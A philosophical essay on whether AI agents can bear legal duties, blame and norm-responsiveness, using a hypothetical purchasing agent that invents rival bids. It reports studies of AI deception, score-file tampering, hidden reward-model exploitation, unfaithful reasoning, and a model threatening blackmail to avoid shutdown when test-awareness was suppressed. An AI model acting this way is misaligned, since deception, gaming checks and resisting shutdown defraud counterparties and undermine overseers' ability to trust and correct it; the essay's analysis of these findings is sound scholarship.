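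O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that software is only a tool with the example of a stabbing. We blame the attacker, not the knife. But if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They would impose duties on AI agents because those agents, unlike an ordinary knife, can reason about the law and adjust their behaviour, so their proposal does not rest on convention alone.

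Many legal duties also refer to mental states. Fraud, for instance, usually requires knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is true. O'Keefe and colleagues think an intention may largely be a disposition to act in ways that further some end. If that is wrong, courts could still infer the equivalent of an intention from outward evidence, as they do with human defendants. For example, a court could check whether the purchasing agent had opened the list of bids before it wrote the email. This rule might work in law, but it would not answer Searle. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that it would, and they want rules that protect people whatever the truth about machine minds.

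### Whether an analogy with human conduct would do

According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), AI agents that act in the world will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, however lawyers classify them. But complying with a law is different from being subject to it. A dog that stays off a private lawn behaves as trespass law requires, although that law imposes no duty on dogs.

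O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, considers a way around this difficulty. Courts could say that an AI agent broke the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. People already speak this way about a king who is immune from prosecution. This would work well enough for the false email, since it is easy to imagine a human buyer writing it.

O'Keefe thinks the comparison will become harder as AI agents become less like people. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 300 copies of itself, and each copy tells a different supplier something slightly different while predicting almost perfectly what the others will say. No human could do this, so a jury would struggle to decide how the law would treat a person who did. The comparison also fails for any new law that applies only to AI agents, because no human could break it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and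 Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some conduct that is harmless when people do it could be damaging at the speed and scale of machines.

A further reason to give a purchasing agent a duty is that the supplier could then sue the company under the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Some scholars would extend this rule to companies that use AI agents, but it applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, and an agent without duties cannot commit one. The agent's duty would then matter mainly because of what it allowed the supplier to claim from people. Legislators could achieve much the same result by making companies liable for their software's false statements, so the argument shows that the duty would be convenient, not that it is necessary.

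O'Keefe and colleagues also want developers to build agents that obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that this is harder than regulating ordinary software, because training shapes a model's behaviour without reducing it to fixed rules. A law requiring the purchasing agent to be honest would not ensure that it was.

### Limited personhood and the laws against it

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, goes further and argues for limited legal personhood. Each advanced AI system would operate through a company with a defined purpose, and a second company under human control would own the first. The operating company could hold assets, make contracts and appear in court. People could end the arrangement if it worked badly. Brensing reports that a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is in development.

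Brensing separates legal agency, a way of organising responsibility, from moral status, which concerns what we owe a being. Companies can make contracts despite having no moral status, while many animals that have it cannot. He can therefore recommend a legal position for AI systems without deciding whether they are conscious.

Owners could use such companies to avoid paying. If the purchasing agent's company had only a few hundred dollars in the bank, the supplier might win its case and recover almost nothing. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki raised a similar worry in 2017 about companies that algorithms might control. Brensing answers that the human-controlled owner would remain liable in the end. This protects the supplier, but it also means that the owner, rather than the AI system, ultimately answers for the harm. Strictly speaking, the legal person is also the company through which the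 AI system operates, not the system itself.

Some American states have passed or proposed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho's 2022 law also covers environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law has a longer list that includes plants, bodies of water and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from owning property or managing companies.

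These laws need not rule out the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to give AI agents duties but not personhood, although a court might read "personhood" more broadly than they do. The laws also do not show that machines lack any particular power. Utah's legislators can decide whether the state's courts treat the purchasing agent as a person. Ohio's legislators could require courts to treat software as nonsentient, but that requirement would not prevent a future machine from suffering if it were able to suffer.

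### Whether a practice can be mistaken

History suggests that communities can be wrong about who answers to norms, which would be impossible if practice alone decided it. In 1457, a court at Savigny in Burgundy sentenced a sow to death for killing a boy and spared her piglets because nobody could prove that they had taken part. The court treated the sow as answerable for a crime and followed a procedure that people at the time accepted. Few people now would conclude that she had a duty not to kill.

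Someone who holds that practice confers standing can try to argue that the court made a mistake by the standards of its own practice. A trial is supposed to give the accused a chance to answer the charge, and the sow could not answer. This is a good explanation, but it depends on what the sow was unable to do. With slavery, communities made the opposite mistake and refused people standing they ought to have had.

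Fenoglio concedes that communities can sustain errors and manipulation as well as truth. He claims to explain where standing comes from, not to judge whether people have conferred it well. But the dispute over the purchasing agent is largely about whether people would be right to hold it to a norm, and describing their present habits cannot settle that.

Law is different because legislators can create a legal duty by enacting it. If a foolish statute made it an offence for a sow to kill, the killing would be illegal, but it would not follow that the sow had done something morally wrong. Likewise, a statute could give the purchasing agent a legal duty of honesty without changing its moral standing.

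### What exemptions for infants depend on

Infants are the exemption people accept most easily, and it seems to depend on what infants can do. Nobody blames a baby for pulling someone's hair. Adults expect more of children as they learn to understand what they are doing and to control themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise say the law separates protection from duty because some beings have interests but little or no ability to reason about the rights of others.

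Convention still partly decides who answers to norms. Children become criminally responsible at ten in England and at fourteen in Germany, though they mature at about the same age in both countries. Legislators choose the age within a range set by children's abilities, so no country could sensibly choose an age of one or forty.

Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should also hold infants responsible if doing so had some social value. Even if publicly censuring babies made their parents more careful, it would be absurd to say the babies deserved it and unfair to make them suffer for it. If that is right, social benefit is not enough to make a being answerable, and a practice of blaming the purchasing agent would need a justification besides its good effects.

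Children also suggest that capacity need not always come first. Parents ask a three-year-old to say sorry before she fully understands what an apology is, and treating her as answerable helps her learn to answer for what she does. A practice can therefore help to create the abilities that later justify it. Whether this could happen with machines depends on how they learn. A purchasing agent that keeps notes might record a supplier's complaint and stop inventing bids, but one that starts each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones would not learn from the complaint.

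Comparing machines with humans creates what Behdadi and Munthe call a demarcation problem. A standard high enough to exclude every machine may also exclude some people who should be included, and one that includes all those people may also include machines. For example, requiring strong feelings of guilt might exclude the purchasing agent, but it might also exclude an honest woman who rarely feels guilty. Requiring only the ability to give reasons and respond to criticism would include her, and perhaps the agent too. Behdadi and Munthe are unsure how serious the problem is. It is less serious for someone willing to exempt some adults from blame without giving them less protection, as most people already do with those who have severe dementia.

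### Agentic distrust

How people treat machines can also affect how they treat one another. Facal reports that Alexis Morin-Martel feared people's suspicion of software would spread to human correspondents, and that he called this suspicion "agentic distrust". He was concerned about ordinary social life, which depends on people expecting explanations and apologies from each other, rather than about whether machines really are agents.

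After its experience with the purchasing agent, the supplier might receive an email from a human buyer at another firm, apologising for a late payment and explaining that his daughter has been in hospital. If the supplier mistakes this for automated text designed to win sympathy, it may ignore the explanation and cancel his credit. The supplier should have taken Strawson's participant stance towards the buyer, but would have failed to do so because of what someone else's software did.

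Morin-Martel offered this as a risk, and how often it happens is a question for research. If it is common, people have a reason to err towards treating a correspondent as answerable, even if they think every machine is exempt. That reason is to protect humans, whereas Behdadi and Munthe's argument from caution concerns machines that might be moral agents. But a supplier that gives every correspondent the benefit of the doubt is easier to deceive with an invented bid. A rule that software must identify itself would reduce both dangers if companies obeyed it, and nobody would first have to decide whether the software was an agent.

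## Can a norm cause a machine's behaviour?

A supplier gains nothing by appealing to a purchasing agent's honesty if the norm against deception cannot affect what the agent writes. Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers because a reputation for fair prices is good for trade. He conforms to the norm of honest dealing, but he would have no reason not to cheat a tourist who would never return or tell anyone. A second shopkeeper charges the tourist the usual price because overcharging would be dishonest. The second shopkeeper's conduct is norm-responsive, meaning that she acts as she does because a norm requires it.

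A norm can also affect a machine's behaviour without the machine recognising the norm. A lorry with a speed limiter stays within the law because the law led its manufacturer to fit the limiter. But if the legal limit fell tomorrow, the lorry would carry on at the old speed. A driver who slows down at a new sign, by contrast, does so because he recognises the new limit. Every language model is at least like the lorry, since people's norms shaped its training. The dispute is over whether any model also recognises norms and acts on them, as the driver does.

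### Why both sides care about this power

A duty seems pointless for something that could never act on it. This is why Véliz denies that algorithms respond to reasons, and why Semler tries to show that a robot without feelings could respond to them. Others describe this ability in political terms. For example, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that a sense of justice does not require sentience, though they think current systems lack such a sense.

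The philosopher Thomas Powers argued in 2013 that the moral agency of computers depends on whether they have intentional states that cause their decisions, not on how much people let them do or how well they imitate human autonomy. He thought computers could have such states without being conscious or intelligent. If he is right, a state that represents a low price might have caused the purchasing agent's email, and the agent would meet the condition that Johnson says computers fail. But a goal of paying less is not a norm. Powers's account explains how the agent's own state could cause it to lie, but not whether anything in the agent could have counted against lying.

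Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made that second power central in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. They imagined a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity and enlists when his country fights a just war against them. He obeys the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets, but something is still wrong with what he does, because he does it for the wrong reasons. They also imagined a sociopath who takes no pleasure in harming people but does not see harm as a reason against anything. They thought an autonomous weapon would be similarly deficient even if it made the same choices as a good soldier, because it could not act for reasons at all.

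These examples show that good conduct can have the wrong cause, but not that a machine's good conduct must have one. To reach that stronger conclusion, Purves and colleagues relied on the claim that machines have no beliefs or desires and cannot take a fact as a reason, which functionalists deny. They also argued that nobody can write moral judgment out as a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules cannot reproduce it. This is less of a problem for language models, which learn from examples rather than a written list.

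Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes moral conformity, which is acting in accord with norms, from moral ownership, and proposes three conditions for a machine to have an ethics of its own:

- Moral reasoning: it can work out which principles it should follow, as well as apply principles it has been given.
- Moral intentionality: it intends to do what is right according to those principles.
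- Moral reflection: it can criticise its principles and revise them when it finds inconsistencies.

Lu compares how people explained the success of two game-playing machines. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people attributed its victory to its enormous searches and the rules its designers had supplied. When AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, they attributed its success partly to an understanding of the game that it had developed itself, and professionals began to study its moves. For Lu, a machine would own its morality if its moral behaviour required the second kind of explanation, but this would not settle whether it was responsible or had moral standing.

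AlphaGo found new ways to win, but its designers gave it the aim of winning, so the comparison is better evidence that a machine can find original means than that it can have principles of its own. Lu also sets a higher threshold than responsiveness to norms. A woman who learned from her parents that lying is wrong can tell the truth because of that principle, even if she has never tried to derive it. Lu says that current language models fail the condition of moral reasoning because they produce apparent moral judgments by predicting the next word. That is a claim about how the models work, although Lu's criterion is supposed to concern what a system can do.

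### Sarma's argument that optimisers cannot follow norms

A preprint by Sarma (2026), *Agency and Architectural Limits*, offers the most direct argument that no norm can govern a language model. It sets aside consciousness and considers only how the system controls what it does. In outline:

1. An agent must have some boundaries that it never trades against anything else, and an alarm that halts its processing when one of them is threatened.
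2. Training on a single reward number makes every value tradeable.
3. A system trained in this way does nothing but maximise.

Therefore, a language model trained in this way is an instrument and not an agent.

The alarm in the first premise has to work without reasoning. Any finite system's reasoning sometimes fails, so an agent needs something to monitor it. If the monitor also reasons, it can fail too and needs a second monitor, which needs a third. Sarma thinks only a direct interrupt can end this regress. When an aircraft's instruments contradict each other, an autopilot keeps calculating the best course from bad data. A human pilot stops relying on the calculation because continuing is impermissible, not because stopping has a higher expected value.

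The second premise concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences as a single score. Training then adjusts the language model to raise that score. Sarma argues that if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. On this view, the purchasing agent would lie whenever a lie scored higher than the truth.

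Sarma argues that every variation of this method has the same problem. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only makes refusing score higher, and a cleverly worded prompt can make complying score higher still. The principles in Constitutional AI also become part of that score. A separate filter that blocks false bids would control the model from outside without making it responsive to a norm. Engineers could rank honesty strictly above price, but Sarma replies that the point at which the system turns from honesty to price reveals how much honesty is worth. This last reply is weak, because a buyer who first rules out every false statement and then looks for the best price has no price at which she would lie.

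Sarma uses the argument to explain *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which American lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered that they were. In Sarma's view, an agent without evidence for its claim would have stopped, but ChatGPT produced the kind of text that its training favoured, so it neither lied nor malfunctioned.

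### Whether a trained model maximises reward

The third premise rests on a confusion between the probability of the next word and the reward that training increased. The purchasing agent picks each word by its probability, and normally nothing calculates a reward while it runs. Even a program that always picks the most likely word is maximising the probability of the next word, not the reward.

Sarma can answer that training built the reward into those probabilities. But a system shaped by rewards need not pursue them. A girl whose parents taught her honesty by praising her may, years later, tell an awkward truth that nobody will praise. Sarma makes the same point about evolution, which selected human beings for reproductive success without making them maximise it. People act on the tendencies evolution gave them, and some use contraception. A trained model may likewise act on the tendencies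 it got from training without pursuing reward.

This undermines the calculation about 101 points. If no lie in training earned that much, the training did not determine what the purchasing agent would do if a lie could. It might refuse, or it might lie for far fewer points. Researchers would have to test the agent to find out, because the form of the training score does not determine the answer.

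Sarma limits the conclusion to systems in which maximisation determines everything, and treats other designs as an open engineering question. So even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that every possible machine is exempt from moral norms.

### Whether the argument would exclude people

Humans also learn from rewards. Many neuroscientists think that certain brain cells signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it received, and that the brain uses this signal to adjust behaviour. Sarma replies that rewards do not determine everything people do, because other parts of the brain can override their influence. If so, learning from a reward number does not by itself prevent something from being an agent, and Sarma needs separate evidence that nothing in a language model can override the influence of rewards.

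The first premise may exclude some people more directly. A utilitarian thinks that every value can in principle be weighed against others, and might tell the truth even when it harms her greatly because the balance of happiness requires it. She would cross any boundary if enough happiness depended on it, but it would be odd to call her an instrument. Ordinary people also give way under enough pressure. Sarma says that a person who gives way still has the capacity to stop, which a machine that gives way never had. Both behave the same way, so this difference has to come from the claim about the machine's design.

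It is also unclear why the alarm must work without reasoning. An interrupt can fail just as a calculation can, so any sufficiently reliable monitor would end the regress, whether or not it reasons. Sarma illustrates the alarm with a hand that jerks back from a hot stove. But people do not pull their hands away because a norm requires it, whereas an honest buyer who deletes a false sentence usually does so because she understands what is wrong with it. A reflex-like alarm would explain why she stopped, but not why stopping was a response to the norm.

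Sarma adds that outside observers can show that a system lacks the alarm but can never prove that it has it. If so, no experiment could establish that a machine meets the first premise. Experiments can still test the weaker claim that something in the machine represents a norm and affects what the machine does.

### Changing what a model represents

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic came close to testing whether a norm can cause a machine's behaviour. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a tool that finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can then see which patterns are active while the model is writing something else, and can remove a pattern or replace it with another. According to Anthropic's *A global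 workspace in language models* (2026), a model asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs answered 8, but answered 6 when researchers replaced its internal "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, which shows that the pattern was a cause of the answer and not just a sign of it.

In the experiment most relevant to norms, researchers interrupted the model Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through ordinary tasks and asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do. They trained it to base its answers on a document of principles that Anthropic had written, but did not train it on how to do the tasks. They then ran two tests without asking it to reflect.

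In the first test, the model read 27 long records of an agent that had searched for a software bug, failed to find one and planted one itself. The model then had to continue as that agent and write a short progress report. Another language model graded the reports from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The second test used 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive. In one, a legal assistant was instructed to exaggerate risks so that clients would pay more. The researchers then removed the patterns for words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" and repeated both tests.

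| Test | Original model | After reflection training | Original model, patterns removed | Trained model, patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, the training improved the score by 0.18, and removing the patterns reduced the gap between the two models to 0.03, so these patterns were difference-makers, at least roughly. In the second test, most of the improvement must have come from something else. Removing the patterns raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also made the original model more deceptive, so the gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25.

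This is good evidence that moral vocabulary inside a model can change how honestly it behaves. Nothing similar happens in the lorry's speed limiter. But the evidence does not show what the patterns represent. "Honest" might stand for a requirement that counts against a false report, or for a topic or writing style that makes admissions more likely, as thinking about the sea makes the word "ship" more likely to come to mind. Removing the pattern would reduce honesty in either case.

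Anthropic developed both the model and the method, and an automated grader assigned the scores. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, has independently replicated some of the paper's wider findings on another model.

### Good conduct with the wrong cause

The same tool revealed a possible counterpart to Kant's first shopkeeper. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and also plans to shut the model down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never tried to blackmail him. But "fake" and "fictional" were active inside it as it read the emails, and when researchers switched off such patterns, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good conduct may therefore have depended partly on recognising a test. (This is not quite the shopkeeper's motive, since a model that thinks a story is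 fictional may not be trying to please an examiner.)

A model can also represent something bad about what it is doing and do it anyway. In a test before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. An internal pattern labelled "manipulation" was active as it typed the false numbers. If a similar pattern was active in the purchasing agent while it invented the bid, that would suggest that the agent represented its message as deceptive, but not that it took this as a reason to stop.

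Another experiment bears on Sarma's alarm. Researchers identified which of two options Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the other. The word "BUT" became strongly active inside the model. Even so, it went on to argue for the option it had not preferred in 88 per cent of cases, and ended its answer there in 11 per cent. When the researchers started its answer with a factual error or a choice that did not fit the person described, it nearly always corrected itself or ended its answer.

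So when the model had to act against its own preference, something like an alarm was present but seldom stopped it, whereas in the other cases the model usually stopped or changed course. Sarma could object that ending the answer was just the most probable continuation, but that is true of everything a language model writes, so it cannot distinguish cases in which a model responds to an error from cases in which it does not.

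The researchers also looked for representations of reward in a model that a different team had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide this. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were among its most active words, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without this training. This suggests that a model that has learned from rewards does not necessarily represent reward while running. The evidence is limited, because the tool mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single word, and a system might maximise something without representing it at all.

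### Whether models report their real reasons

The supplier cannot see the purchasing agent's internal activity, so it can only ask the agent why it mentioned a rival bid. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. In a common version of the test, they add a hint to a question, such as a claim that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

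A model's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint only about 25 per cent of the time. In a keyword count on reasoning models with publicly available weights, 87.5 per cent of the private reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers shown to users did. The agent's working notes may therefore be a better guide to why it invented the bid than any explanation it emails to the supplier. A keyword count is a crude measure, though, because a text can mention a hint without stating that the hint decided the answer.

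*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which the reasoning models QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 reported what influenced their answers much more accurately than models that do not reason first. However, the comparison used only one kind of hint, which encouraged the model to agree with the user. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that written reasoning tends to reflect the real process when a model needs it to solve the problem, but that a model may also keep writing out reasons long after it has settled on an answer.

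People also give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning, which Sarma treats as a sign that a system is only an instrument. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody concluded from this that they could not act for reasons.

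An accurate report would not settle the matter either. The purchasing agent might truthfully write that it invented a bid because invented bids lower prices, which would be a cause but not a norm. Hint tests would bear more directly on norms if the hint were a norm. Researchers could tell the agent that the company forbids unverified claims, see whether the false bids stop, and check whether the agent gives the rule as its reason.

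### Whether models' values are consistent

Someone who refuses to lie because lying is wrong should not become more willing to lie as the lie gets worse. A norm that works as a reason should have similar effects in similar cases and stronger effects in more serious ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences have this kind of order. They were responding to Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who had found that models have coherent values and that larger models' values are more coherent.

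Ajayi and colleagues took descriptions of states of the world and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They kept 100 of these ladders after checking that the order of the versions was clear. A ladder might run from a charity that barely helps anyone to one that transforms a whole town. They then asked each model to choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model chooses the fourth version over an unrelated statement in 50 per cent of trials, it should choose the better fifth version over the same statement at least as often. Any drop in this rate from one version to the next counts as a failure.

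They tested 16 configurations of models from several companies. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed. Scores ranged from 10.1 per cent, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had not been trained as an assistant, to 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average, so the failures were not simply due to confusion about which versions were better.

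Size did not explain the differences, but reasoning often helped:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The test is strict because one different answer in 20 can make a whole sequence fail. By looser measures, the models' choices followed the order of the ladders fairly well. Ajayi and colleagues report that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom. This finding needs more data, since they had only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom. The researchers compare the models with a perfectly coherent chooser rather than with people, who might also fail some sequences.

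These results support doubts about whether models have stable values, but they also count against Sarma. A system that gave every state of the world a single score, and always chose the state with the higher score, would pass every sequence, whereas the models fail about two in five. Sarma could reply that training rewards pieces of text, not states of the world, so a model might respond to wording that has nothing to do with value. But that reply makes it harder to predict that the purchasing agent will trade honesty for money at some fixed rate.

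Other studies find more stability. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models answered a questionnaire about values in English and Chinese, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.954 or more for every model. A later study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), compares generations of Qwen models and finds that the values of later and larger models form tighter clusters. These findings are compatible with those of Ajayi and colleagues, because a model, like a person, can describe its values in the same way every time and still apply them unevenly to new cases.

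None of these tests required a model to keep to a norm when breaking it would have been useful. Many of the ladders concerned American politics or personal finances. Preferring a better state of the world also differs from recognising a duty. An agent could want suppliers to be well informed and still see nothing wrong with deceiving one of them.

### An experiment that could separate the two

To find out whether the purchasing agent is honest because of a norm, researchers would have to vary the norm independently of everything else that could make it honest. Some negotiations allow bluffing. In a training exercise, for example, both sides might agree beforehand that either may invent rival bids. The researchers could also tell the agent that a reviewer will mark it down for any invented bid, whether or not the parties allow them. If the agent still wants a low price, there are three simple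 predictions:

| Parties' rule | Reviewer penalises invented bids | Agent that follows the norm | Agent that avoids penalties | Agent with a fixed habit of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bluffing | Yes | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| No bluffing | No | Honest | Bluffs | Honest |
| Bluffing allowed | Yes | Bluffs | Honest | Honest |
| Bluffing allowed | No | Bluffs | Bluffs | Honest |

A real agent that took the norm seriously might still give up bluffing in the third case to avoid the penalty, so the second and fourth cases are the most informative. Only an agent that follows the norm should be honest in the second and bluff in the fourth. Researchers would also need to reword the rules each time to make sure the agent was not reacting to a familiar phrase.

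Researchers could then look inside the agent in the second case for a state that represents the ban on bluffing. If suppressing this state made the agent bluff, and adding it to the agent in the fourth case made that agent honest, the representation of the norm would have caused the change in behaviour. To separate the effect of the norm from the topic of honesty, they could suppress the representation of the ban while leaving intact the agent's ability to tell which statements are false. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when it no longer recognised a test as fictional, they would also have to repeat the experiment while suppressing any suspicion the agent had that it was being tested.

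A clear result would put the purchasing agent closer to the driver than to the lorry. Someone who agrees with Searle that a program's internal states represent nothing would still object that the researchers had only found a pattern that they themselves interpret as a ban. The result would not satisfy Lu either, because an agent can follow the parties' rule in all four cases without asking whether the rule is good.

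## Which normative statuses depend on which causal powers?

If duties, blame and claims depend on different powers, a machine could be exempt from some norms and not from others, as some people and animals already seem to be. For example, even if researchers ran the experiment on the purchasing agent and found that a norm against bluffing shaped what the agent wrote, it would not follow that the supplier could fairly blame the agent for a lie, or would wrong the agent by lying back.

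### Infants, psychopaths and guide dogs

An infant has claims on adults but owes them nothing. A company seems to be the opposite, since most people think it has duties to its customers but nobody thinks it can feel pain.

Psychopaths are harder to place. A man without guilt or sympathy who cheats a widow out of her savings can still recite the law against fraud, and a court will convict him of breaking it. He also has claims on others, since it would be wrong to beat him, and his neighbours have good reason to call him callous. But philosophers disagree about whether the widow's resentment is fitting if he cannot see her loss as a reason against doing anything. Someone who calls him exempt may mean only that her resentment is not fitting.

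The philosopher John Sullins compares robots to guide dogs. People praise the trainer for her skill and sacrifice, but they also praise the dog. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an order to cross the road when a car is coming. But if a dog fails to notice a car, nobody thinks it broke a duty, and the trainer retrains it or finds it another home. The dog also has claims against cruelty that don't depend on its work.

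An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects to comparing machines to dogs because people engineer machines from the start, and because the comparison could do harm in practice. Dogs do differ in origin, since they have appetites and fears before anyone trains them. But people still praise a dog even when its trainer deserves much of the credit. A greater weakness of the comparison is that "good dog" may be only encouragement, which we would offer whether or not we thought the dog deserved credit in the way a human rescuer does.

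According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people normally assume every agent is also a patient, but they could give robots only some rights and duties.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Being responsible may also be more than one status. The philosopher David Shoemaker, building on work by Gary Watson, distinguishes three:

- Attributability: the act expresses something about the agent, such as what it cares about.
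- Answerability: others can ask the agent to defend its reasons for the act.
- Accountability: others can hold the agent to a demand, for example by resenting or punishing what it did.

*Owning Decisions* explains that accountability usually presupposes that the agent knew what it was doing and had control over it. Shoemaker also connects accountability to regard for other people, so he can say that cruelty is attributable to a psychopath even if the psychopath is not accountable for it.

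In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) used accounts like Shoemaker's to argue that people can hold machines responsible in some ways but not others. In a follow-up paper, he explains that he relied on two competing views of responsibility. On the first, whether someone is responsible is a fact that others can discover, while on the second it depends on how people react to the agent and deal with it. The second view makes it easier to hold a machine accountable, because people could start by criticising it and see whether it improves. But this view needs some way to rule out practices like the trial of the sow at Savigny.

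Shoemaker's distinctions give different results for the purchasing agent. If it invented a bid once in a thousand negotiations, the lie would reveal little about it. If it invented one whenever a supplier hesitated, "dishonest" would describe a stable tendency, although Barandiaran and Almendros would deny that the agent cares about anything. Porter argues that the unforeseen harms of autonomous systems are attributable to the people who decided to delegate the task. Both attributions could be correct here, since the message might express the agent's tendencies and leaving the agent unsupervised might express the managers' indifference to honesty.

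The supplier can also ask the purchasing agent for its reasons. *Should Care Robots Answer?* holds that moral answerability requires sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards, and finds that care robots still have limitations. The purchasing agent would give an answer, but models often leave out what influenced them, so its explanation might be just another negotiating tactic.

Accountability is the most demanding status. It requires knowledge and control, which List also requires, and it may also require regard for the supplier. Whether the agent could have such regard depends on whether regard requires feeling.

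*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that when writers ask whether a machine is "blameworthy," some mean whether it can deserve punishment, while others mean whether it has to explain itself. The supplier could reasonably demand an explanation from the purchasing agent without thinking that the agent deserves to suffer.

### Punishing a machine

Sparrow thought that nobody could punish a machine that cannot suffer. Zac Cogley, in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, argues that future military robots could be blameworthy without feeling pain. A robot that works among people cannot rely on fixed rules, because people are too unpredictable, so it has to learn from criticism. Cogley thinks it will therefore need "machine guilt", a state that represents that the robot did something wrong and how serious it was, and that makes the robot revise how it judges such actions.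 He expects these robots to have moral abilities only in their own field, much as AlphaGo can play Go but not chess.

A spam filter already corrects itself in a similar way. When a user moves a legitimate email out of the spam folder, the filter registers the error and adjusts, and it could give more weight to errors that matter more. Nobody thinks the filter is guilty. Cogley can reply that the filter represents mistakes but not wrongs. In that case, a robot's blameworthiness depends on what its internal states represent, and the fact that it corrects itself does not settle what they represent.

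The purpose of punishment also matters. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* distinguishes the view that blame is appropriate only if someone deserves it from the view that blame is appropriate if it is likely to improve their behaviour. Retraining the purchasing agent might improve its behaviour, but deserved punishment has to be bad for the offender. Deleting the agent would prevent it from finishing its orders, but this is hard to see as a penalty if nothing matters to the agent.

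People may want to punish machines anyway. Cogley describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven items, and the researchers made sure that everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Of the players, 65 per cent held Robovie accountable to some degree, whereas none held a vending machine accountable. A hidden researcher was controlling Robovie, so the experiment is evidence of how readily people blame robots, not of whether robots deserve blame.

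### If moral prohibitions do not bind machines

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves drew a surprising conclusion from the claim that robots are exempt. Many people think it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, even if this saved five others. Consequentialists disagree, because they think the right act is always the one with the best results. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review of the book in which their 2017 chapter appeared, Talbot and colleagues argued that robot ethics should be consequentialist because robots are not really moral agents. This could be so even if consequentialism is false for people. The reasoning can be set out like this:

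1. Robots are not moral agents.
2. Moral prohibitions, such as the one against killing one person to save five, apply only to what moral agents do.
3. So these prohibitions do not apply to what robots do.
4. What a robot does can still have better or worse results.

Therefore, a robot should do whatever has the best results.

Premise 2 fits some explanations of the prohibition better than others. If the point of the prohibition is that nobody should make himself a killer, it no more applies to a robot than to a landslide. But the prohibition may exist to protect the man on the bridge, who has a claim not to be used as a brake. He would be used in the same way whether a person or a robot pushed him. A defender of premise 2 can reply that a claim has to be against someone with a duty, so the man's claim is against the people who built the robot or put it on the bridge.

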